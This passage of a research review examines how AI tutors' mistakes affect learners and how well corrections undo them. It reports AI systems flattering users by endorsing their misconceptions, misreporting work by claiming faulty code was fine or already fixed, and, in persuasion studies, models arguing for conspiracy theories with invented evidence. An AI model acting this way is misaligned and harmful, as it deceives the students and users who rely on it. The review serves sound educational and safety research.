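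Lessons built around errors have also had some success in schools. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of preparing students for New York's Algebra 1 exam over eight sessions. In one, teachers explained the mathematics in every session. In the other, students took short tests in four sessions, and teachers spent the other four going over the students' errors. Students learned more per hour of teaching with the error-focused lessons, but the benefit varied by teacher.

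### An AI tutor that helps students correct themselves

An AI tutor could give every student this kind of help. In November 2026, Asher, Cao and Carvalho, in *Turning Errors into Successes*, reported an experiment with 400 American adults, none of whom had managed to write an equation for a fence around a field beside a river. Each person practised on three similar problems and, after each attempt, received one of four kinds of feedback:

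- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a diagram and a general explanation
- the same explanation with two or three sentences from a language model about the person's own mistake
- a conversation with a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions

One problem involved 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in a side of length x. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, as if the gate took up the whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate replaced the entire side or only part of it. The participant then corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. If participants hadn't found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it to them.

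Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) in these conversations. On three harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read either kind of explanation. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. Neither kind of explanation reliably led to better scores than the correct equation alone. Participants also found the conversations less frustrating and more interesting than readers found the explanations.

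The gain in learning is promising but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.048, the conversations did not help with the two test questions that went beyond the practised skills, and the test came straight after the lesson. The conversations also took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other kinds of feedback, and no group spent the extra time on ordinary practice. Among those who talked to the tutor, each corrected error was associated with a test score 0.41 standard deviations higher. That may be partly because people who are better at mathematics correct more errors and also do better on tests.

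Asher and colleagues supplied the language model with the correct equation and an explanation of it. Their experiment therefore shows how a tutor that has been given the answer can help students with their own errors, but it does not test what happens when the tutor makes the error.

### False answers that a test supplies

Multiple-choice tests are a closer parallel, because they present students with false statements. On the whole, they help students learn. But *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (Roediger and Marsh, 2005) describes an experiment in which people who had read more wrong options gave more of them as answers on a later test, even though the researchers had warned them not to guess. The wrong options also reduced the benefit of taking the first test. Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues found that this harm was smaller a week later but had not disappeared.

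Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) attribute the false answers to faulty reasoning, which would mean that a student convinces herself that a wrong option is right and later remembers her conclusion. Familiarity with the wrong options does not seem to be the main cause. Marsh and colleagues judge that the benefits of testing outweigh this harm.

James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, gave 128 students passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu, with a true-or-false test either before or after each passage. Some test statements were false, such as one that said Joan took a vow of silence when the passage said chastity. On a final test, students had to fill in the missing word. They gave the false word 19% of the time when they had seen the false statement after reading the passage and 13% when they had seen it before, compared with a baseline of 3% when the first test had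 not covered the fact.

The false statements also did some good. Students answered correctly 50% of the time on facts they had seen in a false version, compared with 46% on facts missing from the first test. A false statement can apparently draw one student's attention to a fact and mislead another about it. Counting only right answers would not have revealed the harm.

Feedback reduces the harm considerably. Butler and Roediger (2008) found that students who got feedback after a multiple-choice test gave more right answers and fewer of the wrong options on a later test. In James and Storm's third experiment, students saw the true version of each statement after judging it and gave far fewer false answers than in the first experiment. Even then, they gave false answers more often for statements they had met after the passage than for those they had met before it.

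Students know that some statements on a test are false, but they usually expect a tutor's explanation to be true, so tests probably understate how readily a student accepts a hallucination. Tests may, however, overstate how firmly she holds on to it, because a student who picks a wrong option has often reasoned her own way to it.

### False feedback

Metcalfe and Eich sometimes gave students false feedback, which is closer to the situation of a student with an unreliable tutor. Students at Columbia University answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each answer, a computer showed them a word in red to learn, which was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one. The students later recalled the red words, then gave the answers they believed were true.

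In two of the experiments, nobody told the students which red words were false. In another, the computer told them immediately, and also gave them the right answer whenever the red word was wrong. The percentages of right answers on the final test were:

| First answer | Red word | Students not told (two experiments) | Students told at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 56% and 42% | 63% |
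| Wrong | False | 2% and 3% | 55% |
| Right | False | 69% and 87% | 99% |
| Right | True | 99% and 95% | 97% |

Students who already knew the answer mostly resisted the false feedback, and it did them no measurable harm once they knew it was false. Students who started with a wrong answer were much more vulnerable. The more confident they were in their own error, the more likely they were to remember the false answer that replaced it. Metcalfe and Eich illustrate this with a question about the largest American state east of the Mississippi. Someone who correctly answers Georgia can reject the false answer, Texas, because it lies west of the river. Someone who answers Minnesota may not know where the river runs, and so has no reason to doubt Texas. Hypercorrection can therefore strengthen a false correction as well as a true one.

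The second row of the table allows a rough version of the subtraction of U, C and N, but here higher scores are better. Students who received false feedback on a wrong answer got about 3% right if nobody corrected the feedback (U) and 55% if the computer corrected it at once (C). Students who received only the true word got 63% right (N). The correction removed about 52 of the 60 points of harm, or 87%, and left a gap of 8 points.

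That estimate has several problems. U comes from different experiments than C and N. Students in C had to memorise the false word, while those in N practised recalling the true one, and this alone could explain the gap. But students in C also knew within moments that the red word was false, so they had no time to believe it or draw conclusions from it. A student who relies on her tutor's mistake for three days could keep more of it. Students also only had to give single words on the test, not reason about new cases.

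False feedback also seems to make true feedback less effective. In the first experiment, the computer gave a false word after every right answer and a true word after every wrong one, without saying which was which. Students later gave the right answer to 48% of the questions they had first got wrong. In the second experiment, the computer labelled each word as true or false, and students gave the right answer to 66% of those questions. Metcalfe and Eich suggest that uncertainty about the feedback weakened hypercorrection. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues, in *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions*, likewise argue that learners must believe a correction for it to work. Few AI tutors would mislead students as often as this computer did, but a student who has caught her tutor in several errors may also doubt it when it rightly corrects her.

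## The view that most harm comes from errors nobody corrects

In one of Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, a computer gave students a false answer and immediately told them it was false. AI tutors seldom correct themselves like this. A tutor that misexplains p = 0.03 will usually carry on with the lesson, and the student finds out only if she notices the mistake herself or if a teacher, a book or an exam reveals it. Some researchers who study AI tutors therefore worry more about how rarely anyone corrects the errors than about how well corrections work.

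In the invented scores from the p-value example, an uncorrected error lowered a student's score by 5 points out of ten and a corrected one lowered it by 2. If the tutor misleads 100 students and only 15 find out, the other 85 lose 425 points in total and the 15 lose 30, so 93% of the harm falls on uncorrected students. A correction that removed all of the error's influence would save only those 30 points. Doubling the number of students who find out would save 45, even with the imperfect correction.

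With these scores, corrected errors do as much harm as uncorrected ones only if about 71 in 100 students find out about the error. Whether real lessons come close to that rate depends on how often learners notice a tutor's mistakes.

### How often AI tutors are wrong

Early chatbots made many mistakes. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to solve algebra and statistics problems in a study published in May 2024, according to KQED. Its methods and answers were wrong about a third of the time. The researchers' techniques for reducing errors still left 13% of the statistics solutions wrong.

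The lowest recent error rate comes from a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had got a maths question wrong. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before it went out. The tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts.

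The true rate may be higher, because the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they edited or rewrote, so the count would have missed any false statement that a tutor approved without noticing. LearnLM's task was also fairly easy. Eedi's platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and prompted it to ask short guiding questions without revealing the answer. A question such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?" contains no claim that could be false.

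An AI tutor can make mistakes even when it has the right answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined GPT-4's feedback to 70 students in Munich who took a mock statistics exam in January 2024. GPT-4 had the lecturer's solutions, yet 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error. The researchers counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student, so some of these errors were small.

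Of the 167 errors, 137 were in feedback on wrong answers. Students got slightly more than half of the answers wrong, so about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones. Feedback was therefore about four times as likely to be faulty when students had answered wrongly and most needed a sound explanation.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from errors that "silently" teach them something false. In one question, the right answer was that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of household income. GPT-4 told ten students who gave this answer that it was wrong and that the true figure was 30 cents. That is annoying, but most students can see that 30 cents is the same figure rounded. In another question, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, and GPT-4 explained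 it to 30 students as if it counted the children. A student new to regression has little chance of catching that. The 3% reading of the p-value is also a silent error, since it doesn't look odd to a beginner.

Newer models still make mistakes in ordinary use. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 900 conversations between people, mostly students, and 35 chatbots set up by college teachers. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. A typical conversation had seven to ten messages, about half of them from the chatbot, so perhaps 2 or 3 chatbot messages in 100 were wrong. A language model did most of the labelling, after agreeing closely with two human coders on a sample of 45 conversations. In a trial with 200 college students, adding instructions that included checking claims and reasoning cut the share of conversations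 with incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1%.

A tutor can also do harm by failing to notice a student's own mistake. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini gave 1,170 replies in the classroom. There was a mistake to find in 555 of those cases, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. It told one child, for example, that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. In another 48 replies, it pointed out a mistake that did not exist. Gemini missed 8 of 45 mistakes in a smaller pilot, so its performance evidently depends a good deal on the setting.

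These rates measure different things, so they cannot be averaged. Still, a student who receives 1,000 messages from a tutor in a term would see about one factual error at LearnLM's rate and 20 or 30 at the college chatbots' rate. If she catches them all, they may do her little harm.

### Learners with a textbook, a search engine and a bonus

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, gave learners a good chance of catching a tutor's errors. They built an introductory statistics chatbot, placed it in an online course resembling those on Coursera, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. A button under each of the chatbot's replies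 let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Tiffany Li works. Participants who encountered the errors got an average of 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

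The errors therefore lowered people's scores by at least half. The comparison is also fair for a lesson, because the control group used a chatbot too, and its explanations were correct from the start. Few studies of corrected errors have such a good baseline of people who never saw the errors.

The chatbot's errors affected some participants much more than others. People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Performance dropped further for women and for people who knew less about statistics beforehand. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

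Li's interviews suggest why a textbook did not help. Many participants looked something up only when a reply conflicted with what they already knew. That can work for an expert, but a beginner's knowledge may be missing or wrong. The statistics student already half believes that a small p-value makes a result nearly certain, so the tutor's false statement matches what she thinks and gives her no reason to open the book. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better, partly because it sounded fluent and confident.

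The practice scores come from people who were using a faulty chatbot at the time, and some may have copied an answer without believing it. Li and colleagues do conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and people's confidence in their own ability. But their design was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

The 15% figure may also understate how often participants noticed errors, because a person can doubt a reply and move on without pressing a button. But the button and the bonus gave participants reason to expect errors, and most students get no such hint. Li suggests that teachers hold back chatbots until students know the basics of a topic. That would protect beginners but withhold help when they are likely to want it most.

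### Learners who gained from wrong feedback

An experiment from the same year seems to contradict this. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems. One group received correct feedback from a language model. In the second group, half of the feedback messages contained an error, and in the third, all of them did. The fourth group received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the lesson.

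Learners who got only faulty feedback and learners who got only correct feedback both improved significantly, and both groups improved more than learners who got none. Those given faulty feedback also spent longer on the task and felt more confused than those given none. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues think that learners noticed something was wrong, took more time over it, and learned from the effort. This explanation would fit the evidence that students can benefit from working through errors, but the researchers did not control who noticed, so it remains an interpretation. They also contradict themselves in their extended abstract about how useful learners found the faulty feedback, reporting that it received both the highest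 ratings and the lowest.

Both results can be true, partly because the researchers compared faulty help with different things. Li's control group used an accurate chatbot, while Steinbach's had no help. Faulty feedback can be better than none and still much worse than correct feedback. A student studying late at night may have no help except a chatbot, so Steinbach's comparison is also realistic, but it can't show how much better students would have done with correct feedback.

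The errors were probably also of different kinds. Maths feedback that contains an error may still show the right method, and a learner who gets a different number can redo the sum. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people learned less from a language model's incorrect explanations than from its correct ones, but more than from seeing only the right answer. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic slips and wrong final answers. Li's team instead planted a false fact about the topic people were trying to learn, which nobody can check by redoing the arithmetic.

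How often the tutor errs may also matter. Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains for learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong, but not for those whose feedback was wrong half the time. This could be chance, but learners soon notice when a tutor is always wrong, while mixed feedback leaves them unsure what to believe. Real AI tutors are right far more than half the time, and a student who has read fifty correct explanations in a row has even less reason to examine the next.

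Prior knowledge probably links the two experiments. Students need some knowledge of the subject to recognise an error, and those who have it may even benefit from the error. Those who don't can only trust the tutor or check another source, and Li's participants rarely checked.

### What people learn from a tutor's track record

A student could also protect herself by learning how reliable her tutor is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending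 on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In the third, with 420 undergraduates, it was a question the participant had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so the chatbot was always arguing for a falsehood. The percentages of people it persuaded in the fifth conversation were:

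| Participant's starting point | Saw the right answers | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people saw the right answers, they learned to discount a chatbot that kept misleading them, although it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. The chatbot's record made no detectable difference when people didn't see the answers, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. After the second experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong chatbot as wrong somewhat more often than the consistently right one, so they apparently had a vague suspicion but did not act on it.

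People also relied on the chatbot from the first conversation, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. People lost trust only when they saw it fail, so a student who never sees her AI tutor's mistakes may go on trusting it as much as she did on the first day.

The table shows that 67% of the people who had watched the chatbot get four out of four answers right then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. This is worrying because, although more accurate tutors will make fewer errors, students who see that accuracy may be more likely to believe the errors that remain. If so, the harm would fall by a smaller proportion than the error rate.

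People are probably somewhat less easily misled in real lessons. The researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements, whereas a tutor that is merely mistaken has no such instructions and may back down when a student objects. But people use tutors for explanations, and explanation accounts for much of the persuasion. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

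Knowledge helped here too. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident in their first answer followed the chatbot about as often when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. At 90% confidence, people followed it about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth.

In some subjects, students get feedback from outside the conversation. A programming student, for example, can run her code and see that it fails. But this feedback only helps students who can interpret it, and *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes cases in which it was not enough. One student repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix a faulty program from an exercise. After several failures, the chatbot told the student that the code had no errors and that the exercise therefore had no solution. Another student had an error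 message they couldn't understand, while the chatbot maintained that it had already solved the problem.

### Tutors that agree with a mistake

The student may also make the error herself. After hearing that a drug trial ended with p = 0.03, she might ask, "So we can be 97% sure that it works?" A tutor inclined to please her may tell her she is right. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

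Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, compared two chatbots' effects on 24 students who were new to machine learning. Both chatbots used the same language model, GPT-4.1, but one endorsed whatever misconceptions the student expressed, while the other corrected them. Each student tried to improve two faulty machine-learning models, one with each chatbot. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each task, such as training data in which one category outnumbered the other ten to one.

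With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and ended up with worse models. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the chatbot that corrected them. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, and students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The study had 24 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the researchers deliberately made one chatbot more agreeable than a sensible designer would. Still, Gemini did not correct children's Scratch mistakes in an ordinary classroom, though nobody had instructed it to leave them.

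Bo and colleagues found this in people who had two chatbots to compare. A student with only one tutor has even less evidence to judge by. She is also unlikely to complain, because a tutor that agrees with her gives her no reason to think either of them is wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A student who knows she doesn't understand p-values may ask a teacher or read a textbook. If an AI tutor gives her a wrong answer and she accepts it, she stops looking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. The questions were difficult and were chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Many were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

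According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Participants gave fewer "I don't know" answers whether they asked for the advice or merely saw it on the screen, and even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

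Film trivia is very different from a statistics course, and hardly anyone can work out the colour of a uniform. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that an AI whose advice is nearly always wrong is unusual, and that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. They cannot yet tell whether people trusted the AI, whether having an answer available made guessing feel easier, or whether fluent wording stopped them from pausing to think. The cause matters to tutor designers because, if it is fluency, a tutor might help by expressing doubt. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot that always expressed doubt led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, though with mixed effects on how much they learned.

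A student who has become 76% sure that her tutor's wrong answer is right may learn well from a correction because of hypercorrection, but she is also less likely to look for one. Hypercorrection experiments don't test whether learners look for corrections, because they show everyone the right answer.

### How many errors stay uncorrected

The strongest objection to this view is that nobody knows how many errors last. Li's participants reported about 15% of errors during a single learning session, and the other experiments were also short. Students go on to lectures, homework and exams, any of which may reveal the mistake weeks after the tutor made it. If courses eventually correct most errors, the harm depends mainly on how much influence remains after a late correction. With the invented scores above, courses would have to correct about seven errors in ten for this to be true.

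Whether an error gets corrected probably depends on the kind of error. One Munich exam question asked for two quartiles, and GPT-4 often drew its feedback from the wrong table. A student misled by that feedback will probably find out the next time she checks her answer against a solution sheet. Misreadings of p-values seem to last much longer, since they were common even among the statisticians and epidemiologists whom Lytsy and colleagues tested and among the more advanced medical students in Eisenhut and colleagues' study. Ordinary teaching evidently leaves many such errors in place, including those that began with a human teacher or a textbook. If an AI tutor repeats one, the rest of the course is unlikely to correct it.

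Teachers can also notice errors that learners miss. More than a third of the errors in the Munich exam came from two of its 38 questions, because GPT-4 made the same mistake for student after student. A lecturer who had read a handful of replies to each question could have found both mistakes and written to everyone affected. That would not help a student who asks a chatbot about p-values at home, in a conversation no teacher reads.

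## Experiments that correct falsehoods told by an AI

A lecturer who finds that a chatbot has misled thirty of her students can send them all a correction. On the first of the three views, the error would still have some influence on them afterwards. On the second, the correction could remove its influence entirely.

Since 2025, several teams have tested corrections of false or slanted material from an AI, but none worked with students in a lesson. Some corrections had no effect, while others left people more sceptical than they were before they encountered the falsehood.

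### A misleading article by ChatGPT

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave American adults an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT wrote the misleading arguments and the researchers edited them. In the second of two experiments, the arguments included invented experts and statistics, such as a nonexistent professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives for technology start-ups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%.

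After reading, participants spent a minute on a word puzzle. They then rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. Each experiment had six groups of about 100 people, 1,223 in total. Three groups were the same both times:

- a never-exposed group, which read a neutral text instead (about a retiring radio host in the first experiment, and three general statements about economics in the second)
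- a group that read the misleading article under the name of a human author, Alex Kennedy
- a group that read the same article under ChatGPT's name

The other three groups also read the article under ChatGPT's name, but with something added. In the first experiment, one group first read a passage praising the reliability of AI systems. Another first read an inoculation, a warning that explained why AI-generated text can be biased or invented. The last group saw the disclaimer that ChatGPT showed its users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

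The article made people more favourable to trickle-down economics regardless of who they thought wrote it, and none of the three additions made a detectable difference. The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but they relied on this article about as much as people who had received no warning.

In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues tried a longer inoculation, a debunking after the article, and both together. The 77-word debunking stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it listed a few criticisms of the theory. Debunking alone reduced reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations. Inoculation alone reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The scores of these two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not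 show that debunking works better than inoculation.

Because there was a never-exposed group, the subtraction of U, C and N is possible here. The groups were about the same size, so the gap between two averages is roughly proportional to the square root of the F statistic that the researchers report for it. F was 37.51 for the uncorrected group against the never-exposed group, and 12.05 for the debunked group against the never-exposed group. The square roots are about 6.1 and 3.5, so about 57% of the article's influence survived the debunking. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

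| What readers of the ChatGPT article received | Influence left (standard deviations) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0% |
| Inoculation | 0.59 | 30% |
| Debunking | 0.48 | 43% |
| Inoculation and debunking | 0.20 | 76% |

Only the group that received both was statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the article. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their data don't support a claim that strong. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The average leftover influence in Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled studies was half that size, which would be even harder to detect.

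The researchers suspect that inoculation alone failed because readers knew too little about economics to find the flaws in the arguments. Their distrust of ChatGPT helped only when someone pointed the flaws out. Likewise, the statistics student may well believe that chatbots make mistakes, but that belief does not help her see that the 3% reading is one.

Some of the influence left after the debunking may also be reasonable. Readers learned that some, though not necessarily all, of the arguments were misleading, and that the theory still had supporters. Someone who took this literally could remain a little more favourable to the theory than someone who had read no arguments.

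### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) corrected false beliefs much more successfully. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Each person then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

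In Study 1, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by an average of 12.1 points among people who heard the case against it. The median conversation lasted about five minutes.

The people who had heard the case for the theory were then corrected in two steps. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that was told to find and rebut each false claim. It was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

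Study 2 repeated this with the ordinary GPT-4o, which misled participants just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points, and the correction then cut it by 15.4, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant rated the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

Study 4 used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. The correction again reversed the increase.

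These results seem to favour the second view, since people ended up less convinced than they were at the start. But this compares people with their own earlier opinions, which were already partly mistaken. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies false. A fairer baseline is people who got a sound account from the start, and the closest group in these studies heard only the case against the theory.

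| Average change in belief since the start | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction that followed | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After hearing only the case against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

Measured this way, the correction removed about 75% of the harm in Study 1 and 61% in Study 2, leaving gaps of 6 and 10 points. These estimates are rough because the chatbot that argued against the theories in Study 1 also made false claims (about 12% of the total), and because the corrective conversation was meant only to rebut particular falsehoods, not to make the whole case against the theory. Still, the misled participants ended up further from the truth after two conversations than people who had only one.

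Correcting false claims one by one may also miss part of the problem. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points because it could pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context. A tutor can mislead in the same way. If it correctly explains that a smaller p-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis but never mentions how plausible it was beforehand that the drug worked, a student may still end up "97% sure", even though the tutor said nothing false that it could withdraw.

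### A chatbot that takes back a health tip

The consent form in the conspiracy studies warned participants that the conversation might contain inaccurate information. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, gave no such warning and used falsehoods more like a tutor's ordinary mistakes. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk, Drew stated a common misconception, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed it, chatted a little more and then received a correction.

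A third of them received the correction from Drew itself, and the others from a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. Every version set out the statement, asked for the person's reasons, presented evidence against the statement and invited the person to reflect. On a 7-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points when Drew made the correction, 2.6 with the web page and 3.0 with Dr. Kerry, and the differences were not significant. The source of the correction did affect people's trust in Drew.

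A drop of nearly 3 points on a 7-point scale is large. However, all of Sen and Lee's participants heard the misconception, so there was no comparison group, and many people believe the claim about iron in spinach without hearing it from a chatbot. Participants who had believed the statement most strongly also changed the most. This fits hypercorrection, but a simpler explanation is that people who start higher on the scale have more room to fall.

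### Writing assistants with a bias

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a form of AI influence that their corrections did not reduce. In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote a short essay while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

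People who received the AI's suggestions moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, compared with those who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards the AI's position. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

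The second experiment tested whether telling people about the AI's bias would reduce its influence. The researchers asked 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI's suggestions, this time from GPT-4, favored one side. Some participants read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

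The experiment differs from a lesson in an important way, so it may support the first view less strongly than it appears to. The messages were about the tool's bias, and the participants held opinions rather than mistaken beliefs about facts. Someone persuaded that the death penalty violates the US Constitution may have a good argument for that view, and learning that a biased program supplied the argument does not refute it. The jurors who could not ignore the illegal wiretap recording were in a similar position. Participants did have some reason to move back toward their earlier views, because a biased assistant leaves out the other side's arguments, but on average they did not.

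Williams-Ceci offers several explanations for the shift but does not yet have evidence to decide between them. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or more easily recall the arguments they have just used. All three involve people's own writing, so they would also apply to a student who has written "we are 97% sure the drug works" in her homework. Because the sentence is now her own, a message about the chatbot may seem unrelated to it.

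Revealing a hidden influence also had only a slight effect on shoppers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book. About 61% of those who talked with a chatbot promoting certain titles picked one of them, compared with 22% of those who used a search engine. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored, without saying anything bad about the books themselves, and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

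### Memories planted by a chatbot

An older experiment shows what happens when a chatbot's falsehood goes uncorrected for a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Some of them then had an interview of 25 questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One question, for instance, mentioned where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that ran on a language model and praised people for their answers. A control group had no interview.

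| False memories, as a share of the five possible | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the language-model chatbot did not fade, and people remained more confident in them than the control group was in its own false memories. But the control group made more mistakes as time passed, so the gap caused by the chatbot shrank from about 26 points to 16. A researcher who tested only the misled group would have concluded that the chatbot's influence had not weakened.

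Chan and colleagues did not correct anyone's memory, so their experiment cannot show whether a correction would have worked. It does illustrate how praise can entrench an error. The chatbot praised people for their attention to the false detail, much as an AI tutor might praise a student for repeating the tutor's mistake.

### Why the results differ

The corrections that worked best gave people the most specific reasons to change their minds. People in the writing-assistant experiment were told about a bias, Spearing's debunking answered seven arguments in 77 words, and Costello's second chatbot went through the false claims one by one. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern alone proves little, but a separate set of experiments by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion.

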